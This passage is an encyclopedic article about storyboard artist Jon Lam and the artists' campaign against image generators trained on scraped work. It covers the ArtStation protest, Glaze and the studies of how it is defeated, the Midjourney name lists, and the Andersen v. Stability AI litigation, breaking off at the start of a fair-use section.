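# Jon Lam, storyboard artist and campaigner against AI image generators trained on artists' work

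## Jon Lam's career and the start of the dispute over AI images

Jon Lam is a storyboard and concept artist who has worked in comics, animated television and video games. Lam also campaigns against companies that train AI image generators (models that produce pictures from written descriptions) on artists' work without permission, and co-founded the campaign Create Don't Scrape. Wider attention came in December 2023, when Lam posted screenshots of online conversations with David Holz, chief executive of the image-generator company Midjourney. The conversations included a link to a list of artists' names. Brigid Alverson, reporting for the comics trade site ICv2 in January 2024, traced the list's spread on social media to that post.

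### From comics to game cinematics

Lam began in comics and character design and "soon fell into storyboarding", as he put it in an undated interview with Toon Boom, *Jon Lam on Echonauts and upgrading your visual storytelling skills*. The interview is the fullest account of the job in his own words. Toon Boom makes Storyboard Pro, the drawing software Lam uses, and published the interview as a customer story, so it is a poor guide to the software's merits.

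Comics work is the least well documented part of Lam's career. A catalogue entry headed *Jon Lam*, based on data from the Grand Comics Database, lists an artist of that name on 13 issues between 2017 and 2020, chiefly as an inker. These include four issues of *Batgirl* and four of *Giles Season 11*, a spin-off of *Buffy the Vampire Slayer*; the rest are single issues of other series, including a *Ms. Marvel Annual*. A profile on a site for collectors of original art, ComicArtFans' *Jon Lam*, adds the publishers Dark Horse, Image, Titan and Archie, and animation work for Skybound Entertainment. Neither page mentions Lam's later job at Riot Games, but this is very probably the same person, because Skybound is the company behind *Invincible*, a superhero series among the storyboard artist's credits.

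Lam's games credits start with Blizzard Entertainment, where he was a storyboard artist in the cinematics department. He worked on the team shooter *Overwatch 2* and told Toon Boom that the short film introducing the character Kiriko was a career highlight. His speaker biography, *Jon Lam*, for the artists' convention Lightbox Expo in October 2023 also lists Blizzard's *Diablo IV*.

Lam storyboarded for television on *Invincible* and on *Star Trek: Prodigy*, an animated series he made with a team at Nickelodeon. The Lightbox Expo biography also lists *X-Men '97*, the studio The Line Animation and Todd McFarlane Productions. It includes two games from Riot Games, the developer of *League of Legends*: the shooter *Valorant* and *Project L*, the working title of a fighting game that Riot later named *2XKO*. The biography lists all of these as "projects and clients", without giving Lam's roles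 or dates.

### What a storyboard artist does

A storyboard is a sequence of drawings that plans the shots, action and acting of a film or game scene. A team making a game cinematic, a short film that plays within a game or promotes it, first uses the storyboard to find out whether a scene works. Drawings take less work than finished animation, so the artist can quickly try a scene several ways and discard most of the attempts.

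Lam told Toon Boom that storyboarding combines blocking (deciding where characters stand and move), acting, cinematography, animation and the choreography of action. "Storyboard artists are film makers," he said. He considers the hardest and most rewarding part of a big franchise to be working out who the characters are. Storyboard artists do this with writers, directors and each other, through many meetings and while working to production milestones.

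Little of this drawing is meant for an audience, and Lam said his boards for work are rough and loose, "as they should be". He advises beginners to watch a favourite film several times, asking each time why the director chose a particular shot or why a passage drags. He also recommends filling a cheap sketchbook with small rough drawings, because good paper makes people nervous about marking it.

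*Echonauts*, Lam's main personal project, is much more polished. It is an animatic, a storyboard edited into a timed video, set in a dystopian science-fiction city. Lam named *Blade Runner*, horror films and the anime of the late 1990s and early 2000s as its inspirations. He started with rough thumbnails in a sketchbook or in Photoshop, designed the main character, and then drew the boards, with lighting based on film noir. He hoped to develop the project into a short or a series, and in the meantime was making proof-of-concept animatics with full creative control.

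### Lam at Riot Games, and Riot's record on generative AI

Lam was working full-time at Riot by January 2023, according to a podcast that introduced him that month. The Toon Boom interview gives his title as senior storyboard artist and concept artist. The latest firm date for the job is 8 January 2024, when ICv2 called him a storyboard artist at Riot. That report is almost three years old, so it doesn't establish where he works today.

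Riot's position on generative AI is unclear. In November 2024 fans noticed that Netflix had apparently used an AI tool to widen a promotional image for *Arcane*, the animated series based on *League of Legends*, leaving one character with a blurred finger and an oddly proportioned arm. Alex Shahmiri, brand lead for Riot Games Music, replied that there was "a strict stance of no AI for anything relating to Arcane", according to PCGamesN's *Riot blasts Netflix's "disrespectful" AI use on League of Legends Arcane screen*. When a fan asked about Riot's wider plans, Shahmiri declined to speak for anything else. Riot had recently advertised for a research intern in generative AI. In August 2025 players accused the company of publishing an AI-made video for the third anniversary of the mobile game *Wild Rift* in China, pointing to a garbled spelling of "3rd Anniversary". David Xu, the game's executive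 producer, apologised for a "creator-made" video that "did not hit the mark" but, as GosuGamers noted, did not admit that it was made with AI. Neither outlet quotes Lam on these episodes.

### How an image generator learns a style

The dispute that drew Lam into public argument is about how developers build these models. They start with training data, a very large collection of captioned images, which they usually get by scraping, the automated copying of material from websites in bulk. The best-known collection is LAION-5B, which covers billions of images from the internet. In January 2023 several artists sued Midjourney, Stability AI and the art site DeviantArt. ICv2 reported that the artists alleged Stability AI's model Stable Diffusion had been trained on LAION-5B, and that the collection included their work, used without consent or payment.

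Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model. During training, software adds random noise, like television static, to a picture. The model receives the noisy picture with its caption and estimates what noise was added. The software compares this estimate with the actual noise and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the next estimate slightly better. Training repeats these steps an enormous number of times. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, using the user's written description (the prompt) in place of the caption.

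An artist's name in a prompt affects the image because the captions used to train the model include artists' names. Portfolio pages, shops and fan sites label pictures with the artist's name. If a name often appears with pictures that share a palette, a kind of line and a way of drawing faces, the model's estimates shift towards those features whenever the name is present. Engineers do not have to program the style in, and the model does not look up the artist's pictures when a user types the name. Generators commonly amplify the effect by making each estimate twice, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerating the difference. A name that rarely appears in the captions has little effect, so artists with many labelled pictures online are the most exposed to imitation.

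The result is style mimicry, in which pictures are made in a particular artist's recognisable style. According to *Creatives Fight Back*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the prompts typically use the phrase "in the style of", and some artists objected to the practice as soon as Stable Diffusion came out.

The name of a website can work in the same way. Users of image generators had found that adding "trending on ArtStation" to a prompt gave more polished results. As The Decoder's *Artists fight "Trending on Artstation" by trending on Artstation* explains, the phrase steers a model towards the site's most popular images in its training data.

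### The ArtStation protest of December 2022

ArtStation is a portfolio site where much of the games and film industry looks for artists to hire. Epic Games, the developer of *Fortnite*, bought it in 2021. In early December 2022, AI-generated pictures began to appear on its homepage among work that had taken people weeks to make. Jon Neimeister, an art lead on the game *SMITE*, said in 80 Level's *ArtStation's Artists Have United in Protest Against AI-Generated Images* that if AI pictures flooded the site, art directors and artists would both leave. Many members also complained that developers had trained the generators on their pictures without asking.

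On Tuesday 13 December, members began posting the same protest image to their portfolios, and by the next day it had filled the site's trending page, according to PetaPixel's *Artists Stage Mass Online Protest Against AI Image Generators*. The image showed the letters "AI" crossed out above text rejecting AI-generated images. PC Gamer's *World's biggest art portfolio site embroiled in user protest against AI art* credits it to the artist Alexander Nanitchkov. PetaPixel reported thousands of participants, while The Decoder reported hundreds.

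ArtStation replied that its guidelines did not prohibit AI tools. On 16 December it introduced a "NoAI" tag. ArtStation's *NoAI Tagging on Projects* (2022) describes the tag as a marker in a page's code that disallows use of the work by AI systems. New terms of service forbade companies to train image generators on tagged work. The tag was off by default, and artists had to switch it on. ArtStation explained that it did not want to become a "gatekeeper" whose terms would "stifle AI research and commercialization". It took no position on untagged work, leaving the matter to copyright law, which it described in the same notice as unsettled.

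PC Gamer called the arrangement an opt-out system, in which work is open to use unless the artist objects. This angered protesters, who wanted the reverse. DeviantArt had already faced the same objection over a similar tag and had responded by applying it to every upload. Carter (2022), in *ArtStation is hiding anti-AI artwork images on its platform*, reported that Tim Sweeney, Epic's chief executive, defended ArtStation's choice by arguing that a default block would also rule out copying that US law permits as fair use. By then ArtStation had begun hiding protest posts, citing its terms of service. Sweeney's argument has some force as a reading of the law, but the opt-out system still left each artist to object, and a tag could do nothing about pictures that scrapers had already taken.

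The protesters got the default they wanted almost four years later, under a new owner. On 10 August 2026, Epic announced the sale of ArtStation to KitBash, a company that sells 3D assets (Epic Games, *Kitbash Acquires ArtStation and Sketchfab*, 2026). In September, KitBash switched on the NoAI tag for all new and existing work and began working with the internet company Cloudflare to block known AI crawlers, according to 80 Level's *ArtStation Will Block AI Crawlers From Scraping Artists' Work*. ArtStation still allows AI-generated pictures, and Creative Bloq found artists asking why it would not ban them. Plunkett (2026), in *ArtStation Has New Owners*, placed most artists' reactions between "finally" and "fine, but it's too late".

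PC Gamer, PetaPixel and 80 Level do not mention Jon Lam in their reports of the 2022 protest. 80 Level did quote Jessie Lam, another storyboard and concept artist, who wanted AI images banned from ArtStation entirely.

A few weeks later, Jon Lam himself spoke on the Creative Theory Podcast, in an episode of about 79 minutes that Chartable's listing dates to 29 January 2023. He and the host, Ilya, discussed his education and route into the industry, the ethics of current AI practices, ArtStation's response to art scraping, and the future use of AI. The episode notes link to news stories about ArtStation's removal of protest images and about a copyright lawsuit involving Stable Diffusion and Getty Images. The notes list the topics but not Lam's opinions on them, though they show that he was discussing scraping in public eleven months before the Midjourney screenshots.

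## The Create Don't Scrape campaign and its demands

Lam had publicly argued against image generators before that podcast. In about December 2022, during the craze for Lensa, a phone app that turned selfies into fantasy portraits, he and the illustrator Gen Ishihara (now Gen Lam) posted slides on the subject on Facebook and Instagram. The slides went viral, according to an undated article on the website Gone Trending. The article is also the fullest record of their argument.

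In the slides, the pair explained that Lensa ran on Stable Diffusion and warned that the app encouraged people to ignore how developers had collected the data. They wrote that the law had not caught up, but "that doesn't make it okay." They named Greg Rutkowski, a fantasy painter whose name users had typed into prompts about 93,000 times. They also showed a San Francisco Ballet poster for *The Nutcracker*, made with Midjourney, as evidence that AI images were already replacing paid work. They wanted the companies to be better regulated so that the technology could coexist with human artists, and did not call for a ban.

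The founding date of Create Don't Scrape is unclear, and Gone Trending does not mention the campaign. The name was in use by October 2023, when Lam's biography for Lightbox Expo called him the campaign's co-founder, with Gen Lam, and gave its website. The biography describes his mission as spreading knowledge and connecting artists with "ethically minded computer scientists", lawmakers and lawyers, to inform legislation and warn the public about the misuse of data and labour.

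Lam's work with computer scientists is the best documented part of that mission, because he shared a panel with one at the convention. Cosmic Book News' *Comic Book Artists Part Of Database Used to Train Midjourney AI* reports that when he publicised the Midjourney names, he encouraged the listed artists to send complaints to the Saveri law firm, which represents the artists suing the company. Any dealings he had with lawmakers are undocumented.

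The latest dated sources on Lam's campaigning are from January 2024. The design magazine It's Nice That (2024) named him as the founder of Create Don't Scrape on 5 January, and the ICv2 report appeared on 8 January. It is unclear whether he still runs the campaign. Other groups now make similar demands. In 2026 the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of artists and media organisations, launched "Stealing Isn't Innovation", which opposes training AI on unlicensed creative work and is supported by the Authors Guild.

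### Consent, credit and compensation

The description of Lam's panel at Lightbox Expo objects to scraping art without "Consent, Credit, Compensation". Neither that text nor the Lensa slides explain what a developer would have to do to meet the three demands. Karla Ortiz, an ally of Lam's, gives more detail in *Written Testimony of Karla Ortiz* (2023), which uses the same three words and which she submitted to a US Senate subcommittee that July. Ortiz is a concept artist on Marvel films and one of the artists suing Midjourney. Lam may not share all of her arguments.

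**Consent** would require a developer to ask before using a picture as training data. Ortiz called this opt-in system "the only way forward". An opt-out system fails this demand almost by definition, because it treats silence as agreement. Ortiz also raised practical objections. Artists would have to monitor a growing number of companies, check again whenever a company updated a model, and find copies that other people had uploaded. Many would never learn that a company had their work. Objecting late would also achieve little, because developers have no cheap and reliable way to remove the influence of particular pictures from a finished model, short of destroying it and training again.

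Ortiz also applied this standard to Adobe, which promoted its Firefly generator as "commercially safe" because it had trained the model on its own stock library, openly licensed pictures and works out of copyright. She objected that contributors to the stock library could neither opt in to the training nor opt out of it. Her objection implies that permission to sell a picture does not include permission to train on it.

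Some artists who work with AI also put consent first. Mat Dryhurst, who makes AI music and art with Holly Herndon, said in The Daily Beast's *Image Apps Like Lensa AI Are Sweeping the Internet* that "consent is fundamental". But Spawning, the group he co-founded, offered artists a way to opt out of training datasets, an arrangement Ortiz rejects.

**Credit** is harder to define. A developer could publish a list of the works in its training data, with their makers. Ortiz asked Congress to require disclosure of the data. Crediting the artists behind each generated picture would be much harder, since a model does not look up particular works when it responds to a prompt. Putting an artist's name in a prompt doesn't count as credit. Ortiz complained that companies encouraged users to do this, and said Rutkowski's name had been used about 400,000 times across three generators by December 2022.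 That is more than four times the figure in the Lensa slides, so both are best read as rough estimates.

An opt-out system does not provide credit, because a developer can run one without naming the artists who stay in. It does depend on some disclosure, since artists have to find their work before they can withdraw it. Spawning's search site, Have I Been Trained?, let artists look for their work in LAION. The Daily Beast reported that Amy Stelladia, an artist who tried the site in December 2022, found most of the work she had posted on DeviantArt and Behance years before. Artists have no equivalent tool for a company that keeps its training data secret.

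**Compensation** would mean paying artists, presumably through licences, but in his recorded statements Lam proposes no rate and no way of sharing the money. Ortiz asked for a right to sue in federal court and claim statutory damages. Under opt-out, artists receive nothing whether they leave or stay. Opt-in at least lets them withhold their work until they are offered a price they accept.

Artists might be paid very little. Gone Trending put Lensa's earnings to date at $29 million and LAION's size at more than 5 billion images. If all of that money were divided equally, each image would earn about half a cent, and an artist with a thousand images in the collection would get less than $6. Compensation would therefore matter mainly to artists whose work developers especially wanted, or under a scheme that paid more for heavily imitated styles.

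### Can artists opt out in practice?

Ortiz argues against opt-out partly by claiming that ordinary people cannot police the use of their work. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) studied a related question, whether artists can keep AI crawlers, the programs that do the scraping, off their websites. Two of the paper's six authors, Shawn Shan and Ben Zhao, also developed Glaze, so they have a stake in protecting artists.

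The usual tool for blocking crawlers is robots.txt, a text file in which a website's owner lists the crawlers that may not visit, but crawlers can ignore it. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 professional artists and found that 59% had never heard of it. Many wanted to use it once they knew what it did, though most did not trust AI companies to obey it. The researchers also examined more than 1,100 artists' websites to see how much control the hosting services allowed, and concluded that many artists lack the technical means to block crawlers.

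The artists' distrust was only partly justified. The study lists 24 names that AI companies use for their crawlers or for related controls. The researchers could observe the behaviour of eight on their own test sites. Seven obeyed robots.txt, but ByteDance's Bytespider did not. Some AI-powered apps also ignored it. Services that actively block crawlers gave stronger protection, but their lists of crawlers were incomplete and they could not stop AI training by Meta or Google. In October 2024, only 17 of the 10,000 most popular web domains used the NoAI tag that ArtStation had adopted in 2022.

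These results support Ortiz's point about the burden of opting out. They also suggest that artists' lack of knowledge and control is a bigger obstacle than the largest companies ignoring opt-outs. A portfolio site can remove much of that burden by blocking crawlers for all its users, as ArtStation began to do in September 2026, but it cannot protect copies on other sites.

The surest way to opt out is to stop posting. The manga illustrator Boichi stopped posting on X in December 2025, after the platform introduced an AI image-editing feature. He said that he believed in AI's future but would not accept the use of his work without consent or proper payment (Iikura-Gross, 2026, *Dr. Stone's Boichi, Other Artists Stop Posting Art on X (Formerly Twitter)*). But most artists need to stay visible where clients look for them.

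### The Glaze panel at Lightbox Expo

Glaze, free software from the University of Chicago, was meant to let artists keep posting their work. On 28 October 2023, Lam appeared in a one-hour session about it at Lightbox Expo, called "Create, Don't Scrape: Glaze protection from AI", with Ortiz, the artists Steven Zapata and Mia Araujo, and the computer scientist Zhao. According to the programme, the session was to cover unregulated generative AI, scraping and style mimicry, then the design, use and limitations of tools such as Glaze, and end with audience questions. The programme does not attribute views to individual speakers.

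A companion session the day before covered the legal side. Lightbox Expo's *2023 Programming Schedule* (2023) lists Ortiz and Zapata again, with Harry Jiang and Travis Manfredi of the Saveri law firm. Lam was not on that panel. The two sessions fit his stated aim of bringing artists together with scientists and lawyers, but the speakers were mostly allies already. Ortiz had helped the Chicago team develop Glaze, and Zhao was one of its authors.

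### How Glaze works

Glaze is mainly a defence against fine-tuning, in which someone trains a finished image generator further on a small set of one artist's pictures. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) reported in *Glaze* that as few as 20 pictures were enough and that the process took an average of 18 minutes on an ordinary graphics card. Fine-tuning makes it possible to imitate artists whose names have little effect in a prompt.

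The software exploits a difference between how people and models see a picture. A model converts an image into a long list of numbers, its features, which represent such things as shapes, textures and style. Small changes to the pixels can alter the features a great deal while a person barely notices. Glaze uses this in several steps:

1. It analyses the style of the artist's picture and compares it with the styles of artists whose work is out of copyright.
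2. It picks one of these as a target. A style too close to the artist's own would give weak protection, and one too far away would need more visible changes.
3. It makes a hidden second version of the picture in the target style, with much the same composition.
4. It adjusts the pixels of the original so that its features move towards those of the second version, and keeps the visible change below a limit that the artist sets.
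5. The artist posts the altered picture. A model that trains on enough such pictures associates the artist with the wrong style, and its imitations come out looking different from the artist's work.

If *x* is the original, *y* the restyled version and Φ the calculation that extracts features, Glaze searches for a change *δ* that minimizes the distance between Φ(*x* + *δ*) and Φ(*y*) while keeping the visible size of *δ* below a limit *p*.

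### What artists told the Glaze team

Shan and colleagues judged success mainly by asking artists. Their first survey had 1,207 respondents, about 4% of whom were not artists, which is probably why the figure elsewhere in the paper is 1,156 artists. Of the artists, 97% expected AI mimicry to reduce some artists' job security, and 88% thought it would discourage new students. More than 95% posted their work online, and 53% of those had reduced or expected to reduce how much they posted. When the researchers showed them imitations of 23 artists' styles, 77% called the mimicry successful or very successful.

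The researchers were surprised that most respondents objected to scraping without permission or payment as well as to AI art itself. One respondent wrote that they would have "no problem" with a generator if its makers asked and paid the artists. This is close to Lam's position, but the survey can't show how common it is among artists in general, because the researchers recruited through professional networks, with help from artists already campaigning on the issue.

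About 93% of the artists rated Glaze as successful at disrupting mimicry, and 92% found the changes too small to spoil the art's value. In a second survey, 151 volunteers from the first rated Glaze under harder conditions. When an artist could treat only a quarter of their online work, 87% still rated the protection as successful. Against the countermeasures the team tried, the figure stayed above 85%.

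### Later tests of the protection

Independent researchers soon reached a much less favourable conclusion. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested Glaze 1.1.1 and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, on the work of five historical and five contemporary artists. They trained models on 18 protected pictures per artist and paid online raters to compare the results with imitations based on unprotected pictures. Imitators could get around all three tools with simple, widely available software, and the best imitations were as good as those made from unprotected art. Glaze's protection weakened considerably even when the researchers only switched to a different standard training setup, without trying to defeat it.

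The raters were not artists, who might have noticed faults that the public would miss. Hönig and colleagues had approached artists, but most were reluctant to help expose weaknesses in tools they relied on. The researchers argue that lay opinion still matters because lay people buy art. That is a fair argument about lost sales, but a weaker one about an art director choosing whom to hire.

The researchers informed the developers before publishing, and the Glaze team responded with version 2.1, which protects against the attacks in the paper. Hönig and colleagues doubt that updates can solve the problem. Artists have to protect their pictures first, and the protection on a downloaded copy cannot change, so an imitator can wait for a better way to get around it.

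Research since then has mostly supported them. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a finding by Foerster and colleagues that Glaze's changes follow patterns that recur from picture to picture, so software can learn to remove them. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) concludes that readily available image-to-image models are enough to defeat such protections.

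Protection also varies a lot between pictures. Kang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*, tested six methods, not including Glaze, on 300 artworks. They set a pass mark at which raters judged about half the imitations to have lost the style or be too distorted to use. With one setting for every picture and a limit on visible changes, about 18% of the artworks failed on one measure of style, rising to 48% among the quarter hardest to protect. Choosing a setting for each picture cut the overall failure rate to about 4%, but when an imitator first cleaned the pictures thoroughly, no setting protected many of them.

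Glaze may still stop a careless imitator, but artists can't rely on it. It also requires them to protect each picture themselves, and Ortiz dislikes opt-out for the same reason.

### The case made by artists who use AI

Other artists took the opposite view in *Artists Using Generative AI*, a letter to the US Copyright Office by Timm, Dadabots and colleagues. The deadline to sign it was 28 October 2023, the day of Lam's panel in California. The signatories describe generative AI as part of their craft and say they have no interest in using it to copy existing works.

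They mainly argue that copyright should continue to let people study existing works, including by automated means, to make new ones. They say the tools depend on broad and varied training data, so strict rules on training would damage their own art. When a generated picture infringes someone's rights, they would deal with it case by case under existing law. They point out that nobody restricts photocopiers or synthesisers just because some people misuse them.

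Other artists stress what the tools let them do. In a statement that Creative Commons published with an earlier open letter to Congress, Nettrice Gaskins called AI imaging a continuation of what she had learned in computer graphics courses. David Triguero, who is building a science-fiction world of stories, podcasts and video, said that without AI it "would still be a folder of notes" (Dean, 2026, *The AI world-building experiment that's becoming a unique sci-fi franchise*). Connie He, who worked on Pixar's *Inside Out 2* and then joined Google DeepMind, expects generative AI to bring more variety to animation (Foley, 2026, *Why a former Pixar artist sees AI as the future of animation*).

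Lam does not appear to have answered the letter directly, but the Lensa slides address its central comparison. Gone Trending reported that he and Ishihara responded to the claim that all art is derivative by saying that artists combine "reference material, personal taste and life experiences", whereas a program depends on other people's property, which companies use commercially without consent. Ortiz went further and told the Senate that a model "cannot create anything it has not already seen". That is too strong, since generators routinely combine subjects and styles that no single training picture contains. The argument about consent is stronger. Even if a model learns much as a student does, a company still copies billions of pictures to build a product, and it is reasonable to ask it to get permission first.

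The letter's strongest point is that an opt-in rule could leave these artists with worse tools if good generators need very broad data. It gives no estimate of how much worse, and Lam's side does not show that a generator built only from volunteered work would be good enough.

Consent would not settle the question of jobs either. A developer could license every picture, credit and pay every artist, and still sell a product that replaces storyboard artists such as Lam. In June 2026, Jezebel's *Martin Scorsese Promotes Generative AI for Storyboarding* (2026) reported that Scorsese had become an adviser to Black Forest Labs, which develops image generators. Scorsese said that the tool helped him share what he was visualising with his creative team "more clearly and efficiently". FutureParty reported that Ortiz accused him of throwing every storyboard artist he had worked with "under the bus"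 and said that the models had probably been trained on artists' work.

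## The Midjourney artist lists that Lam publicised

After Lam posted the Midjourney screenshots on 31 December 2023, two lists of artists' names circulated online, and many people took them for one.

The list that artists suing Midjourney filed as a court exhibit in November 2023 has about 4,700 names. The Midjourney Style List is a larger online spreadsheet that held some 16,000 "proposed additions", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Viral Lists Reveal Artists Whose Work May Have Trained an A.I*. The two overlap, and the plaintiffs probably took their exhibit from the spreadsheet's main tab, because the exhibit's length roughly matches the number of entries that David Holz, Midjourney's chief executive, had announced.

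### What Holz and others wrote in the chat

The chat took place on Discord, the messaging platform through which people used Midjourney. Holz first posted the list there in February 2022, according to court documents cited in Hyperallergic's *Database of Artists Used to Train AI Leaks to the Public*. He was announcing a new feature and wrote "here is our style list", in a message that The Daily Dot's *‘Are you on it?’* (2024) quotes from the artists' complaint. He said the developers had been "very liberal in building out the dictionary", which consisted mostly of artists' names. He said it contained 4,000 names and 1,000 styles, which users could type into prompts.

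In messages that ICv2 reported, Holz said the names came from "wikipedia and magic the gathering". *Magic: The Gathering* is a trading card game with a huge catalogue of illustrations, and Holz said he had rendered "huge swaths" of its cards as tests. These sources help to explain some odd entries, such as a six-year-old who had made a drawing for a hospital fundraiser in 2021 and whom Cosmic Book News counted among the game's artists. The list left out prominent comics artists such as Dav Pilkey, and ICv2 thought it under-represented Black artists.

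Some people in the chat saw the legal risk. Hyperallergic reported that messages attributed to the software developer Brad Templeton warned Holz of a possible "copyright problem" in training on real artists' work. Another participant suggested using scraped datasets and then "conveniently" forgetting "what you used to train the model", and wrote, "Boom legal problems solved forever". The Art Newspaper, which quoted the remark, read it as sarcasm and identified the writer only as "a chat member". Four people responded with a "100" emoji, a sign of approval. The exchange is evidence of the mood in the chat, but it doesn't show that the writer worked for Midjourney or that the company followed the advice.

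### How the lists spread

The artists filed their exhibit on 29 November 2023, as part of an amended complaint that also quoted Holz's messages. The exhibit was public but attracted little attention for a month.

In a post on 31 December, Lam accused Midjourney's developers of "discussing laundering" and of building a database of artists "who have been dehumanized to styles". He told prompt engineers that their "skills" were not their own. He also wrote that the material was already in evidence in the lawsuit.

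The spreadsheet's owners soon closed it to the public, but the Internet Archive had already saved a copy. PetaPixel's *Court Docs Reveal Midjourney Wanted to Copy the Style of These Photographers* (2024) reports that the tab headed "Proposed Additions" listed photographers including Diane Arbus, Ansel Adams and Cindy Sherman. Elsewhere, the spreadsheet named companies such as Disney and Nintendo.

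Lam mainly brought the lists to more people. Few artists read court dockets, and his posts prompted many to search for their own names. He also directed people to the spreadsheet while it was still open, and reporters got the remarks about copyright and forgetting from his screenshots. The art, photography, comics and business press covered the story in the first week of January 2024.

Some of that coverage merged the lists. PetaPixel reported that the plaintiffs had submitted a database of about 16,000 names to the court. Creative Bloq's *Leaked Midjourney artist database could be a moment of reckoning* also gave the larger figure, for a document "spanning 24 pages", the length of the court exhibit. Ivanova's 2024 *Fortune* article, *Andy Warhol’s Factory made a fortune off other people’s work*, gave a figure of 20,000 names and styles, apparently the sum of the two lists.

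The confusion made suggested names look like court evidence. A name among the proposed additions shows that somebody wanted Midjourney to recognise it. The Art Newspaper described a screenshot in which Holz apparently welcomed the addition of 16,000 artists, but that does not show how many of the names Midjourney later used.

PetaPixel, Hyperallergic and *Fortune* all asked Midjourney for comment. None had received a reply when it published.

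### Does the evidence support "laundering"?

Lam's word implies that Midjourney took artists' work and then disguised where it came from. The lists do not prove even that it took the work, because they contain words for users to type. A generator learns a style from captioned pictures, so adding an artist's name to a dictionary does not teach it that artist's style. Midjourney is very unlikely, for example, to have learned a recognisable style from the six-year-old's work. The Daily Dot nevertheless described the 4,700 names as "included in the training corpus".

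The chat does provide an indirect link. Holz promoted the names as a working feature, and a name can only reproduce an artist's style if the model was trained on it alongside suitable pictures. Templeton's warning also makes little sense unless the developers were training on artists' work or planning to.

The plaintiffs allege that Midjourney trained on LAION-5B, a dataset that a German non-profit compiled. They filed a separate exhibit of training images that they identified as their own work, which is better and more direct evidence of copying than the list of names. Midjourney has since acknowledged, in written answers to the plaintiffs, that it filtered LAION-5B and an earlier LAION collection to prepare images for training.

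In a 2022 interview with *Forbes*, quoted by Smithsonian Magazine, Holz had also admitted that Midjourney did not seek consent from living artists or permission to use work under copyright. He argued that there was no way to find a picture online and "automatically trace it to an owner". Asked whether artists could opt out, he said the company was "looking at that". Tracing the owners of billions of pictures is difficult, but that does not explain why Midjourney couldn't contact artists whose names it had gathered itself.

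Together, these facts are good evidence that Midjourney trained on work by many of the listed artists without asking them, but they do not prove it for every name. An artist missing from both lists may still have pictures in LAION.

The evidence that Midjourney disguised its sources is much weaker. Holz shared the list with Midjourney's users and discussed consent on the record with a journalist. The only person who talked about forgetting the sources is unidentified and was probably joking.

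"Laundering" fits better in a looser sense that does not require anyone to have hidden anything. LAION asked that people use its collections only for academic research, and the plaintiffs allege that Midjourney knowingly used LAION-5B in a paid service. If they are right, a research project supplied a company with pictures that the company had no permission to use, which is a serious complaint.

### Lam's appeal to the listed artists

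Lam used the attention to find support for the lawsuit. He referred listed artists to the Saveri law firm and urged them to join as plaintiffs. He told people who thought the case had collapsed that it was "still alive and well".

The photographer Tim Flach, president of the Association of Photographers, found his name on the list. He called its publication "a great catalyst for artists to come together and challenge it" and said he would be willing to take part, according to a press report excerpted in Slashdot's *Thousands of Artists Allege Midjourney Used Their Work To Train AI Software* (2024). Matthew Butterick, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, said artists from around the world had shown interest.

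Despite this interest, the number of named plaintiffs fell from ten in January 2024 to eight by January 2026. The plaintiffs want the judge to certify the suit as a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, so artists would not need to sign up individually. In the parties' *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026), the plaintiffs estimate that the class has millions of members, whom they describe as people whose copyrighted work the companies used for training. An artist's place in the class would therefore depend on the training data, not on either list.

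### *Andersen v. Stability AI*

The cartoonist Sarah Andersen and the artists Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz filed the case in California on 13 January 2023. Center for Art Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Artists' Intellectual Property* (2024) reports that on 30 October Judge William Orrick found their complaint "defective in many respects" and dismissed most of it. He did not dismiss the claim that Stability AI had directly infringed copyright by copying images for training, and he allowed the plaintiffs to rewrite the rest.

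According to the law firm Akin's summary, *Amended Complaints Filed in Copyright Cases* (2023), the plaintiffs had to specify which copyrighted images were involved and say more clearly whether the generated pictures were "substantially similar" to them. In response, they filed the November complaint, which included the list of names and added more plaintiffs and a fourth defendant, the video-generator company Runway.

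On 12 August 2024 Orrick let the main copyright claims proceed to discovery, when the parties must hand over evidence. He accepted two of the plaintiffs' theories as plausible. One is that a trained model is itself an infringing copy because it contains their works in a transformed state. The other is that a company that distributes the model is in effect distributing those works. Both depend on whether the works survive inside the model in some form, which he left for later. A judge deciding whether to let claims proceed asks only whether they would succeed if the alleged facts were true, so Orrick did not find that anyone had infringed.

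Midjourney also faces claims under the Lanham Act, the main US trademark law. The plaintiffs say that it imitated their distinctive styles and led people to think they endorsed its product. The court exhibit list probably matters most for these claims, because it shows Midjourney's chief executive promoting a feature with artists' names. It is less useful for the copyright claims, which concern the copying of pictures.

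Discovery has shown that it can be hard to trace a model's training data. Stability AI handed over about 100 terabytes of training data in more than 260,000 files or other stored objects. The plaintiffs complained that the data had no index and that the company refused to say which files belonged to which model. Stability AI replied that it had supplied the data as it normally stores it and had met its obligations.

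The case may also reveal little about Midjourney's other sources. In June 2025 Magistrate Judge Lisa Cisneros ruled that Midjourney's datasets from outside LAION were "not relevant" to the copyright claims against it as then written. In January 2026 the plaintiffs asked to amend the complaint again, saying they had found evidence of additional copying by Midjourney and DeviantArt.

Disney, Universal, Warner Bros. and other studios are suing Midjourney separately and have obtained wider access. On 29 September 2026 a magistrate judge approved an arrangement requiring Midjourney to copy all the images and videos used to train versions 4 to 8 of its model into storage controlled by the studios' lawyers, according to *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) on PayAuthors, a site that tracks AI copyright cases. This does not make the data public, so artists still can't search it.

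Judge Orrick has twice postponed the hearing on summary judgment (a decision without a trial) in the artists' own case. In February 2026 he moved it from 4 November 2026 to 17 February 2027. On 28 September he moved it again, to 29 September 2027, as PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports. At the same hearing he will consider whether to certify the class. There is no trial date. The artists requested both delays, and Stability AI opposed the second. Orrick wrote that he did not expect to allow any more. The hearing is now due more than four and a half years after the artists sued.

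### Is training fair use?

The companies' main defence is fair use, which US courts judge by four factors:

- the purpose of the copying, including whether it is "transformative", meaning that it gives the material a new purpose or character
- the nature of the original work
- how much of the work was copied
- the effect on the market for the original

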